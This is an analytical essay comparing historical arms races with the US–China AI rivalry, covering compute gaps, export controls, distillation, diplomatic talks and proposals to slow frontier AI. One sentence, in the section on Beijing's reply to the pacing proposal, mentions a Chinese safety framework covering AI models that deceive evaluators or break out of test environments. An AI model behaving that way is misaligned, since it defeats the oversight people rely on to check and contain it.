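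Russia's yards built slowly, and its Black Sea Fleet was laid up for eight months of every year. Rear Admiral Reginald Custance, the head of British naval intelligence, concluded in 1900 that the Russian navy could not sustain a long struggle at sea. By 1901 he hoped the Black Sea Fleet would enter the Mediterranean so that Britain could destroy it. The French naval staff thought so little of Russian seamanship that it opposed joint operations.

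But Russia still wanted a large fleet. An economic boom in the 1890s had paid for more weapons, many of them for use in Asia, and after Japan destroyed its fleets, Russia spent half its budget for new military equipment on the navy. Seligmann is therefore persuasive about France, but Huntington's explanation fits Russia better. The attachés' reports are good evidence of what the Admiralty believed, and the war with Japan supported their low opinion of the Russian navy. The reports also suggest that Britain kept counting Russian battleships under the two-power standard even though its own experts doubted that many of them could fight.

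The four races that "petered out" included three withdrawals, by France in the mid-1860s and in 1902, and by Germany in 1911–12. The other endings were a slackening by both sides on land and the destruction of the Russian fleet.

### The Soviet retreat, 1985–91

By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had roughly the equal standing with the United States that its leaders had wanted. Its retreat grew out of a dispute over shorter-range missiles. In 1976 it began replacing its old missiles aimed at Western Europe with the much better SS-20. Sergey Radchenko, who wrote the chapter on the Soviet Union for Mahnken and colleagues, thinks that Soviet leaders were trying to make up for the West's lead in technology. NATO feared that they were trying to gain an advantage, and in late 1983 the United States began to deploy new missiles in Europe. Soviet leaders felt that one of these, the Pershing II, put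 them about five minutes from destruction. Soviet negotiators walked out of the arms talks.

Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. That summer he announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons, whatever the United States did. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, and at a summit in Reykjavik that October he and Ronald Reagan nearly agreed to halve their long-range arsenals. The treaty they signed in December 1987 eliminated both the SS-20 and the Pershing II. Gorbachev then withdrew forces from Central Europe without asking for equal withdrawals in return.

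The Soviet Union gave up less in long-range nuclear weapons than this account suggests. It had about as many ICBM warheads in 1990 as in 1985, and the 1991 START treaty set the same ceilings for both countries. It kept parity in long-range weapons, where it had once been the challenger, but gave up its lead in European land forces and intermediate-range missiles. It also stopped trying to respond to each new American programme, while the United States went on modernising. These changes amount to a withdrawal but not to disarmament, since the Soviet Union kept thousands of long-range warheads.

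Historians disagree about why the Soviet Union withdrew from the race. One explanation is economic strain. Days before the Reykjavik summit, Gorbachev told the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, that the United States was trying to exhaust the Soviet economy and that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the race. Economic strain explains why Gorbachev wanted relief, but his predecessors had wanted it too. Leonid Brezhnev told the party in 1972 that tension with the United States was taking money from the domestic economy, but promised in the same speech that existing weapons programmes would go ahead. Radchenko adds that the country was in many ways richer and better equipped in 1985 than when Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build the bomb.

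Others give more credit to American pressure. Between 1979 and 1984 the United States began replacing or improving its missiles, submarines and bombers together. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, said openly that stealth bombers would force the Soviet Union to spend enormous sums on air defence, in a statement reprinted alongside Huntington's essay. Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against ballistic missiles, worried Soviet leaders because they could not afford to copy it. According to Stevenson, assessments on both sides already suggested that the military advantage was shifting to the West, even without the shield.

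The timing fits this explanation only in part. Moscow first reacted to the Pershings by leaving the talks, and it made its concessions under a new leader. In the early 1960s, when the United States had pulled far ahead in missiles, Moscow had responded with the largest build-up in its history. American pressure therefore seems to have made the race less attractive without determining what a Soviet government would do.

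Gorbachev's own beliefs best explain why he offered much more than a freeze. A leader who cared only about money could have frozen the arsenals and kept up the political contest, much as Brezhnev did. The nuclear accident at Chernobyl in April 1986 shocked Gorbachev, and he said that it let him feel the "breath" of nuclear war. He told close advisers that the Soviet Union really wanted disarmament and could no longer fool anyone, although he helped to conceal a biological weapons programme for years.

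Stevenson thinks that Gorbachev began by looking for more room to manoeuvre in the Cold War. After 1988 the withdrawals from Central Europe had effects that he could not control, and by the end of 1991 the Soviet Union no longer existed. Gorbachev chose to begin the retreat but did not plan everything that followed, so evidence about its later years does little to explain why it began.

### What makes a state withdraw

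Huntington thought that a state would accept defeat in a long race if doing so did not damage its vital interests. Historians' accounts suggest four more conditions: a leading state that has shown it can and will stay ahead, a more urgent threat elsewhere, a shortage of money, and a political settlement or new leadership that changes what is at stake. To test these conditions, we also need races in which the challenger did not withdraw, so the table includes four.

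| Challenger | Leader could and would keep its lead | Challenger's vital interests seemed safe | More urgent threat elsewhere | Short of money | Settlement or new leadership | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France at sea, 1866 | Yes | Yes | Yes, Prussia | No clear sign | No | Withdrew |
| France at sea, 1902 | Yes | Yes | No clear sign | No clear sign | New navy minister | Withdrew |
| Germany at sea, 1911–12 | Yes | Yes | Yes, France and Russia | Yes | No | Withdrew |
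| Soviet Union, 1985–91 | In technology, not in numbers | Yes, at first | No | Yes | New leader | Withdrew |
| France on land, 1890s | Yes | Yes, with Russia's help | Partly, Britain at sea | Yes | Boulanger's movement collapsed | Both slackened |
| Soviet Union, 1962–64 | Yes | In doubt | Partly, China | Yes | New leader | Built more |
| Germany, 1938–39 | Yes, from 1938 | Not as Hitler saw them | No | Yes | Munich agreement | War |
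| Japan at sea, 1941 | Yes | No | No | Short of raw materials | No | War |

The leading state's will and means to stay ahead appear in some form in every row, so they cannot explain why the results differ. Soviet leaders in the early 1960s could see that the United States had the lead and intended to keep it, and they responded by building more. Japan faced a similar problem in 1941 and attacked. A challenger that cannot win the race has a reason to stop, but it may also have a reason to fight early or try harder.

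Financial trouble is no better a predictor of how a race will end. It helped to end Germany's naval challenge and the Soviet one, and it led Chile to agree to the treaty of 1902. In 1939, however, it made war more likely, because Germany and Britain each doubted that they could keep paying for the race. Stevenson argues that this made both sides more willing to take risks. A government that is running out of money wants the race to end soon, but it may prefer a treaty, a retreat or a war.

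A threat elsewhere explains well why France withdrew in 1866 and Germany in 1911–12, since both governments needed money and men for their armies. It does not explain the Soviet retreat, in which Stevenson considers diversion to another contest insignificant. A second threat can even add to a build-up. From the mid-1960s, tension on the Chinese border was one reason the Soviet Union made more weapons than ever.

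New leaders can slow an arms race or speed it up. Gorbachev and Pelletan cut back, while Brezhnev's government, which replaced Khrushchev's in 1964, built faster. Settlements also have a mixed record. The Munich agreement led to more arming, and the Anglo-French settlement of 1904 came after France had turned away from battleships.

Huntington's own condition best separates the states that withdrew from those that did not. All four that withdrew could lose the race without expecting the winner to attack them or take something essential. France in 1866 and Germany in 1912 depended on their armies for safety, and Gorbachev still had thousands of warheads. The Soviet leaders of 1962 were much less secure, with few missiles and weak silos, and Japan in 1941 feared losing the raw materials it needed for its economy and its war in China.

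Officials in a state that withdrew could disagree at the time about whether anything vital was at stake, even if it seems clear afterwards that nothing was. Tirpitz thought Germany had vital interests at stake, but the German government overruled him, which suggests that the answer depended on who was in charge as well as on geography. Leaders can also be wrong, as Gorbachev was about how much the Soviet Union could concede and still survive. With only four withdrawals, we can say at most that a challenger needs to feel safe without winning and needs some reason to spend its effort elsewhere. That reason has varied from case to case.

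### Failure as a trigger

Political scientists have studied the related question of how *enduring rivalries* end. In these rivalries, two states confront each other repeatedly over decades, and by some estimates they account for more than half of all military disputes. Cox (2010), in *Why Enduring Rivalries Do—or Don't—End*, argues that a rivalry ends only after at least one state has failed badly both abroad and at home. The failures discredit the hardliners and usually bring major changes in political leadership, and the new leaders are willing to bargain.

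Cox concludes from two pairs of rivalries that failure at home and abroad is necessary to end a rivalry but not enough. Israel defeated Egypt and Syria in 1967. In Egypt, the defeat and domestic troubles let President Gamal Abdel Nasser remove hardline opponents, but Israel did not respond until Egypt and Syria surprised it in the war of 1973 and its economy faltered. Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979. Syria also moderated its policy under a new ruler, Hafiz al-Asad, but never reached a treaty with Israel. Peru made peace with Chile after both had suffered setbacks, but its dispute with Ecuador lasted into the 1990s, partly because Peru had already obtained much of what it wanted.

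The Soviet Union in 1985 fits this well. It was stuck in a war in Afghanistan, its campaign against the Pershings had failed, its economy was weak and it had a new leader. Germany's withdrawal in 1911–12 followed a diplomatic failure over Morocco and budget trouble, but the same Kaiser and chancellor stayed in office. They turned to other rivals without changing their outlook, and Germany was at war with Britain two years later. France also kept its ruler in 1866. A state can evidently leave a race without the political upheaval that Cox thinks is necessary to end a rivalry.

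Failure can also start a race. Russia gave way to Austria-Hungary over Bosnia in 1909 because its army was not ready for war, and the humiliation pushed it to rearm. Khrushchev's failure to keep missiles in Cuba in 1962 left the Soviet Union with a slower and more expensive build-up at home. Leaders seem to retreat after a failure if they blame the goal, and to rearm if they blame a lack of weapons.

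Other statistical findings are less stable. Some studies find that rivalries tend to end after a change of political system, or when one of the states is becoming more democratic, but Cox notes that choosing a different period can reverse such results. Researchers also disagree about which rivalries to count. Their lists range from 34 to 290 rivalries, and a comparison of six databases found only 23 that appear in all six.

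### Racing against a rival who has stopped

Britain learned within months that France had turned away from battleships, because French ministers argued about naval policy in public and attachés read what they wrote. Other withdrawals have gone unnoticed for years. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* describes two American programmes that continued at full speed although their rivals were not competing. It relies mainly on Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* and Daniel Ellsberg's *The Doomsday Machine*.

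The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, began as a race against Germany. German scientists had been the first to split the uranium atom, and the physicist Leo Szilard feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt to warn him. Roosevelt approved a bomb programme in October 1941, and spending on it eventually reached 0.4 per cent of national income in a single year.

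Germany considered a similar effort but decided against it in June 1942, continuing only a small research program. Its officials expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The leading German physicist, Werner Heisenberg, also couldn't rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The Allies did not know about the decision. Their own most expensive work still lay ahead, and they did not achieve their first nuclear chain reaction until December 1942. Fear of a German bomb motivated many scientists on the Allied project until Germany surrendered in May 1945, almost three years after the decision.

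The American race with Germany to build the atomic bomb was a wartime contest, so it falls outside Huntington's definition of an arms race, but it shows that one side can keep going after its rival has stopped. By July 1945 the government planned to use the bomb, which had been built against Germany, on Japan. Some scientists reconsidered, and that month Szilard and about seventy others asked the United States not to use it unless Japan had first refused a chance to surrender.

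Belfield thinks that the mistake brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps ten years. This is plausible, because the United States would have found it harder to justify the cost in peacetime, but it is hard to check, because other governments also knew that a bomb might be possible. The best evidence is Soviet behaviour. According to Radchenko, Soviet industry mobilised fully to build the bomb in the months after Hiroshima, and espionage helped the Soviet Union to finish within four years. The American project therefore gave the Soviet Union both a reason to build a bomb and a design for one.

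The second case is the "missile gap". In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, a panel advising President Dwight Eisenhower warned in the secret Gaither Report that Soviet missiles would soon outnumber American ones. Air Force and CIA analysts expected several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, recalled that nearly everyone there was obsessed with the problem. He and a colleague did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect a pension.

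Khrushchev decided in 1958 not to build a large force of the first Soviet ICBMs, while boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to Ellsberg, American intelligence found in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four ICBMs, all at one site. The United States had about forty. Ellsberg concluded that Khrushchev had deliberately passed up his only chance of being able to disarm the United States, which undermined the belief that he was planning to conquer the world.

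Unlike Germany in 1942, the Soviet Union had only postponed its effort, and its large build-up followed later in the 1960s. Belfield suggests that the American programme helped to provoke the build-up, citing an October 1961 speech in which a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, revealed that the United States knew it was ahead. Belfield treats the largest nuclear test in history, nine days after the speech, as part of Khrushchev's reply, but Khrushchev had announced the test several days before Gilpatric spoke. There is a stronger case that the speech influenced his decision to send missiles to Cuba the next year, because they would have partly closed a gap that was now public knowledge.

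The United States had made the same kind of mistake a few years earlier. Between 1954 and 1957, its intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range bombers. Huntington notes that exaggerated reports of Soviet aircraft production helped persuade Congress to give the Air Force an extra $900 million in 1956. According to Belfield, the Soviet Union had 30 M-4 bombers that year, and design flaws kept them from reaching the mainland United States. The American bomber force grew to more than 2,500.

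Even an open withdrawal may not convince a suspicious rival. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons, and the country destroyed its stocks. Soviet leaders had evidence of the withdrawal but did not believe it. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972, assumed that the Americans would cheat, and built the largest biological weapons programme in history, though other motives may have contributed. Outsiders cannot easily verify that a rival has destroyed its stocks, and may suspect it of keeping secret laboratories.

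Governments can also underestimate a rival. After the missile gap, American forecasters spent the 1960s predicting too few Soviet missiles, so a government that assumed its rival had stopped would have been wrong. Belfield advises treating information about whether a rival is really racing as very valuable. In 1961 the United States could get that information by counting missiles, without Soviet permission. In 1942 it depended on a decision made in private, and the Allies had no comparable way to find out.

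## What the American and Chinese AI programmes are trying to achieve

Washington has to judge whether China is trying to beat the United States to the most powerful AI. It got this kind of question wrong about Germany in 1942 and about the Soviet Union in the late 1950s. Outsiders can use satellite photographs to find data centres, the buildings full of chips where companies train and run AI models, and estimate how much computing they do. The two governments' intentions are harder to establish, and private companies with their own plans do most of the work in both countries.

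The United States leads and China is the challenger, but it isn't obvious what they are competing in. In their naval race, Britain and Germany both counted battleships. With AI, a government might want the best models, the most computing power or the widest use in its economy, and it could be ahead in one and behind in another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong.

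### What Washington wants

The Trump administration's declared goal is superiority. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in the title and calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI*. The administration also speaks of "global AI dominance", and in 2026 Trump proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" None of these statements gives a ratio or size of lead that would be enough. According to the Action Plan, the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards, which suggests that winning means gaining market share as well as having the best model.

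Earlier American policy had something closer to a ratio-goal. For years the government tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in advanced chips. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said this was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". The next month the government restricted sales of the best AI chips to China.

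The United States has since both tightened and loosened the controls. In December 2025 the administration decided to let Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, sell its H200 to China under certain conditions. The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chip, so the decision was close to the old policy of staying a fixed distance ahead. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. A government that cared only about its lead would hardly have allowed these sales, and Rendall and colleagues take the decision as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing.

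The government tightened the controls again in November 2026, when BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs them, issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power they could not buy as chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That equals about 760 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard measure. The rule also requires licences for certain exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

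The same rule abolished a Biden-era rule that would have capped chip exports to most of the world, and BIS said it remained committed to spreading American technology. BIS also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule and directed BIS to act. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing it. The disagreement is the closest we have to private evidence of American goals. Officials seem to agree that the United States should lead, but not on whether it should do so by refusing to sell chips or selling them to as many countries as possible.

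*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can match the most competent humans in every intellectual field. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a state is racing to AGI if the main aim of its AI policy is to get there first. Such a state would avoid restraining its own developers and would try to slow its rivals. The United States has been fairly consistent in leaving its developers unrestrained, but has tried to slow its rivals only on and off. The case for racing also assumes, among other things, that another state is racing or soon will be. If China is not, the United States has much less reason to hurry.

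### How far behind China is

In September 2026 Trump said that the United States was ahead of China in AI "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was explaining a refusal to share American AI with China and gave no basis for the figure. On published tests, the best Chinese models have usually trailed the best American ones by months rather than years. Those tests cover only released models, and companies may be using stronger ones themselves.

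American officials say that China has stayed this close mainly through *distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents on the practice for a report that NDTV carried as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from a model made by the American company OpenAI, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. This lets a team that is short of chips pay for an expensive answer once and reuse it many times.

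Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. How much distillation contributed affects how we should interpret a gap of a few months. If the Americans are right, Chinese models are close partly because their developers can copy American ones, and China would find it hard to overtake the United States by the same method. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. When American officials complained at talks in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique and promised nothing definite.

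The American lead over China is much larger in computing power than in models. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains the usual unit, the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's peak speed divided by that of an H100. This ignores differences in memory and software, which mostly favour Nvidia. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the United States had about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China about 15 per cent. China would then have about 21 per cent of the American level, far below the two-thirds that Germany and the 70 per cent that Japan wanted at sea, and closer to China's 17 per cent in nuclear warheads.

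The gap is wider between the two countries' largest data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes one of China's largest, a site in Inner Mongolia that the Chinese technology company Huawei fills with its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and cost $6.4 billion. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that this was about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, an increase of 74 per cent, while the site's electricity use and cost roughly double.

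China can't easily close this gap with its own chips. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a fast and scarce component. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte grows from nearly three times to nine times over the same period. Multiplying the two leads gives Nvidia roughly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei would produce in 2026 and about 100 times as much in 2028.

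China has far more computing power than Huawei's output would suggest, because Chinese companies also buy, smuggle and rent Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that they will probably go on preferring Western chips for at least a few years when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. China's computing power relative to the United States therefore depends heavily on American export decisions, whatever ratio Beijing wants. This differs from the naval race before the First World War, in which Germany did not have to buy its battleships from Britain.

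### What Beijing wants

China's best-known AI target comes from a plan that the State Council, its cabinet, published in July 2017. The plan called for China to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, lead the world in some areas by 2025, and reach world-leading levels in AI theory, technology and use by 2030, when it would be the world's *zhuyao* centre of AI innovation. English translations usually give this word as "primary", which implies superiority, but it can also mean "major", which would allow the United States to be a major centre too.

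Those who think China is seeking the lead can point to the plan and to what Chinese companies say. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI laboratory DeepSeek, has described AGI as its aim, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was only a step towards *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any human. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay was reportedly influential in Washington, warned that China "isn't at all out of the game yet". Also in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an American programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The strongest version of this argument is that even if China is behind now, it could follow the United States closely for years and pass it late by copying American methods and adding power stations faster.

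This case has two weaknesses. Companies' ambitions are not the government's, and Alibaba has less money to pursue its ambitions than its American rivals. In February 2025 it promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. According to The Brussels Times, the largest American operators of data centres have borrowed more than $350 billion through bonds in 2026 alone. Rendall and colleagues also find neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear race. China's leading laboratories give away many of their models' *weights*, the trained numbers that let anyone run a copy. A state hoping for a decisive lead would have good reason to keep them secret.

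A second reading is that China wants parity. Its leaders reject arrangements that would hold it at its present position, and they object to American chip controls while paying for domestic substitutes. Many states in earlier races behaved this way because they did not want to be at a rival's mercy. But no published Chinese plan names parity with the United States as the goal, and a challenger that wants parity behaves like one that wants the lead until it has caught up. China has about a fifth of American computing power, so it is still far from the point where its behaviour would show which it wants.

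On the third reading, Beijing cares more about using AI widely and making its own than about having the best model. Official plans support this reading best. In August 2025 the State Council set targets for the adoption of AI devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. The Communist Party's guidelines for the 2026–30 five-year plan extend that campaign and call for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. In January 2026 eight agencies published a policy package for AI in manufacturing that encourages distillation to make small, cheap models for factories. Cheap Chinese models have also sold well abroad. The Brussels Times reports that American models' share of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, fell from about 70 to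 30 per cent in a year. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 for a million units of input text, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs $5, about 36 times as much.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argues that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not seem to be racing. They suggest that some Americans believe the story while others exaggerate the threat, and note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. They compare this to past cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competition inflated foreign dangers, as the Air Force did with the missile gap. They also fear that the story could come true if China concludes that it has to race.

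This is a good account of Chinese policy so far, but it doesn't show what China would do with more chips. A government that is short of computing power has to concentrate on cheap models and wide use, whatever it would prefer. Rendall and colleagues say only that China is not behaving "at any rate in public" as if it were racing, and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows how much a state can hide. A very large training effort would be harder to hide than a laboratory because it would need many chips and a lot of electricity, though China could spread the work over several sites.

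On balance, the evidence suggests that the Chinese government currently wants wide use of AI and self-reliance, while some Chinese companies are aiming higher. The government's goal is a form of sufficiency, because it depends on what China needs AI to do. As with nuclear weapons, though, how much is enough also depends on the rival. If American models began to give the United States a large military advantage, the goal of self-reliance would push China towards something like parity at the frontier. That goal is already becoming more ambitious. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a food-delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips.

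### Talks without a slowdown

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start government talks on AI. They settled on two measures in late September, during Xi's first state visit to Washington in eleven years. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

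Neither government agreed to slow down or limit its models or computing power. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the meeting Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". Afterwards he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead does not open up its technology to others. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control but did not propose a halt. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the most practical subjects for the dialogue were uncontrollable agents, misuse by hackers and other non-state groups, and notifying each other of incidents. The two governments can cooperate on all of these without competing any less.

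Trump and Xi went a little further at Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Chinese state media published a more general remark by Xi, who said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control" (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

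The American rule on renting chips had come out only days before. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes Xi's unusually warm welcome for Trump as an attempt to prevent more controls. Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips. An agreement about who gives military orders was easier to reach than one about chips because it does not reduce either side's strength.

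### The pacing proposal and Beijing's reply

In 2026 the main proposals to slow AI development came from companies. In September Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, argued that developers might have to "pace the frontier", or slow work on the most capable models, if those models advanced faster than the safeguards against them. He proposed that an independent evaluator work inside each laboratory with continuing access to training, and that checkpoints take effect when a model showed specified dangerous abilities. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI quickly supported the idea. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, resisted it.

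These companies have goals of their own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that democratic countries should develop AGI before authoritarian ones. OpenAI has also used competition with China to argue against rules on training models with copyrighted material. Zuckerberg wants measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", while Nvidia earns money by selling chips to as many customers as it can. The Chinese laboratories Zhipu and MiniMax have shareholders to satisfy, and Zhao thinks this gives them a reason to release products faster, unless they run short of computing power first. A company may also want a slowdown because it is short of money. The Brussels Times points to rising borrowing costs and local opposition to data centres in the United States, though it accepts that the safety concerns are real. So we cannot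 infer either government's goal from how its companies behave, and a company may be racing mainly against domestic rivals.

Beijing reacted badly to Amodei's essay, which calls for pacing AI development along with a ban on chip sales to China, limits on distillation and better protection against theft of model weights. An opinion article in the Brussels Times says these measures are meant to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" and that a slowdown that also bound China would freeze the race while America was ahead. It reports that the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the essay as fearmongering and that *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called it a Cold War playbook. Germany had seen Churchill's proposals for a naval pause in much the same way.

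The ministry's statement, as Zhao recounts it, was narrower. Asked on 14 September about the calls to slow down and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security, the spokesman replied that threat narratives and "vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI. Zhao points out that this responds to Amodei's framing and takes no position on any particular method of pacing. Chinese officials also share some of the underlying worries. The third version of China's AI safety framework covers models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, although the framework is non-binding guidance for companies.

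Whether pacing would preserve the American lead depends on how the checkpoints work. If the leader reaches a dangerous level of ability nine months before the challenger, and each must pause for six months on reaching it, the gap shrinks to three months while the leader waits, then returns to nine once the challenger has waited too. If instead everyone must wait until adequate safeguards exist, and these take a year to develop, the challenger arrives in the ninth month and both resume level. The second rule would help China. Chip controls work against China under either rule, because they delay its arrival at the checkpoint.

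China therefore had reason to object to the whole package even if it had no objection to pacing. The American government has not offered a slowdown, with or without the chip controls, so China's reaction to Amodei does not show how it would respond to an offer of one on equal terms.

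## Forecasting AI rivalry from the historical record

Neither the United States nor China has proposed an AI slowdown to the other. One of them might still stop competing on its own, as France did in the naval race of the 1860s, and earlier races give a rough idea of how often that happens.

Twelve of Huntington's thirteen races had finished by 1987, and four of the twelve petered out. If we count all four as withdrawals, the withdrawal rate is one in three. That rate depends on what we count, and twelve cases are too few to estimate it precisely. The 95 per cent interval, roughly the range of true rates that would fit the data, runs from about 14 to 61 per cent. The intervals here use Wilson's formula, which suits small samples.

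| Way of counting | Withdrawals | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four races that petered out | 4 of 12 | 33% | 14–61% |
| The same, with the four races of the 1930s as one | 4 of 9 | 44% | 19–73% |
| Strict withdrawals only (France in 1866 and 1902, Germany in 1911–12) | 3 of 12 | 25% | 9–53% |
| Strict, with the 1930s as one | 3 of 9 | 33% | 12–65% |
| Strict, leaving out 1902 because Japan sank the fleet of France's ally | 2 of 12 | 17% | 5–45% |
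| Strict, adding the Soviet retreat of 1985–91 | 4 of 13 | 31% | 13–58% |

The estimates run from 17 to 44 per cent, and a true rate of 20 or 40 per cent would be consistent with every row. The ranges in the table are too narrow, because the formula treats the races as independent. In all three strict withdrawals before 1914, Britain won against a rival that relied on its army for safety. These naval races may be a poor guide to rivalry between the United States and China.

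No strict withdrawal came earlier than fourteen years into its race. If we date the AI race from the American chip controls of October 2022, it is four years old. Eleven of the twelve races lasted at least that long. Over the next five years, four of them ended in war, one ended in a treaty and six continued. If we count the 1930s races as one, the total falls to eight, of which one ended in war, one ended in a treaty and six continued. None of the eight ended in withdrawal, but that would happen about one time in six even if the true rate of withdrawal were 20 per cent. If we date the AI race from China's AI plan of 2017, it is nine years old, and only six races lasted long enough to compare. Over the next five years, two of those ended in treaties, one ended in withdrawal and three continued.

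The twelve races lasted 139 years in all and included three withdrawals, a rate of about 2 per cent a year, or 10 per cent over five years. That is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance of a withdrawal by 2031, and on this record the race will most likely continue. The share of races that ended in war is probably too high to use as a forecast, because all five wars began before any state had nuclear weapons.

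Using the rate also assumes that the challenger is aiming for a particular ratio between its strength and its rival's. If Beijing mainly wants wide use of AI and self-reliance, as its plans suggest, it could fall further behind the best American models without abandoning a goal.

### Findings that carry over

Challengers have usually ended up with less than they wanted. Of the seven cases where the goal and the result are both reasonably clear, France at sea, France on land, Germany at sea and Japan fell short, by margins from about 4 percentage points for Germany to about 30 for the French navy. Britain kept its two-power standard, the United States got parity with Britain by treaty, and the Soviet Union reached rough parity with the United States. Each of those three could build at least as fast as its rival.

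This suggests that China will end up somewhere between its present position and its goal. In computing power, that could mean anything from about a fifth of the American level to equality, a range too wide to be much of a forecast. Comparing what each side can build is more useful. China can't yet match American chips, but *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), argues that it may have the advantage in electricity and industrial capacity.

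Technical leads are also short in AI, and often shorter than they were for weapons. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The company said little about its methods, but the release showed other developers that the approach worked. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. By comparison, Britain launched its first ironclad thirteen months after France did, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did. Arbel and Tokson give several more cases from AI. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built some of its models on Meta's, and Meta then reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out what DeepSeek had done.

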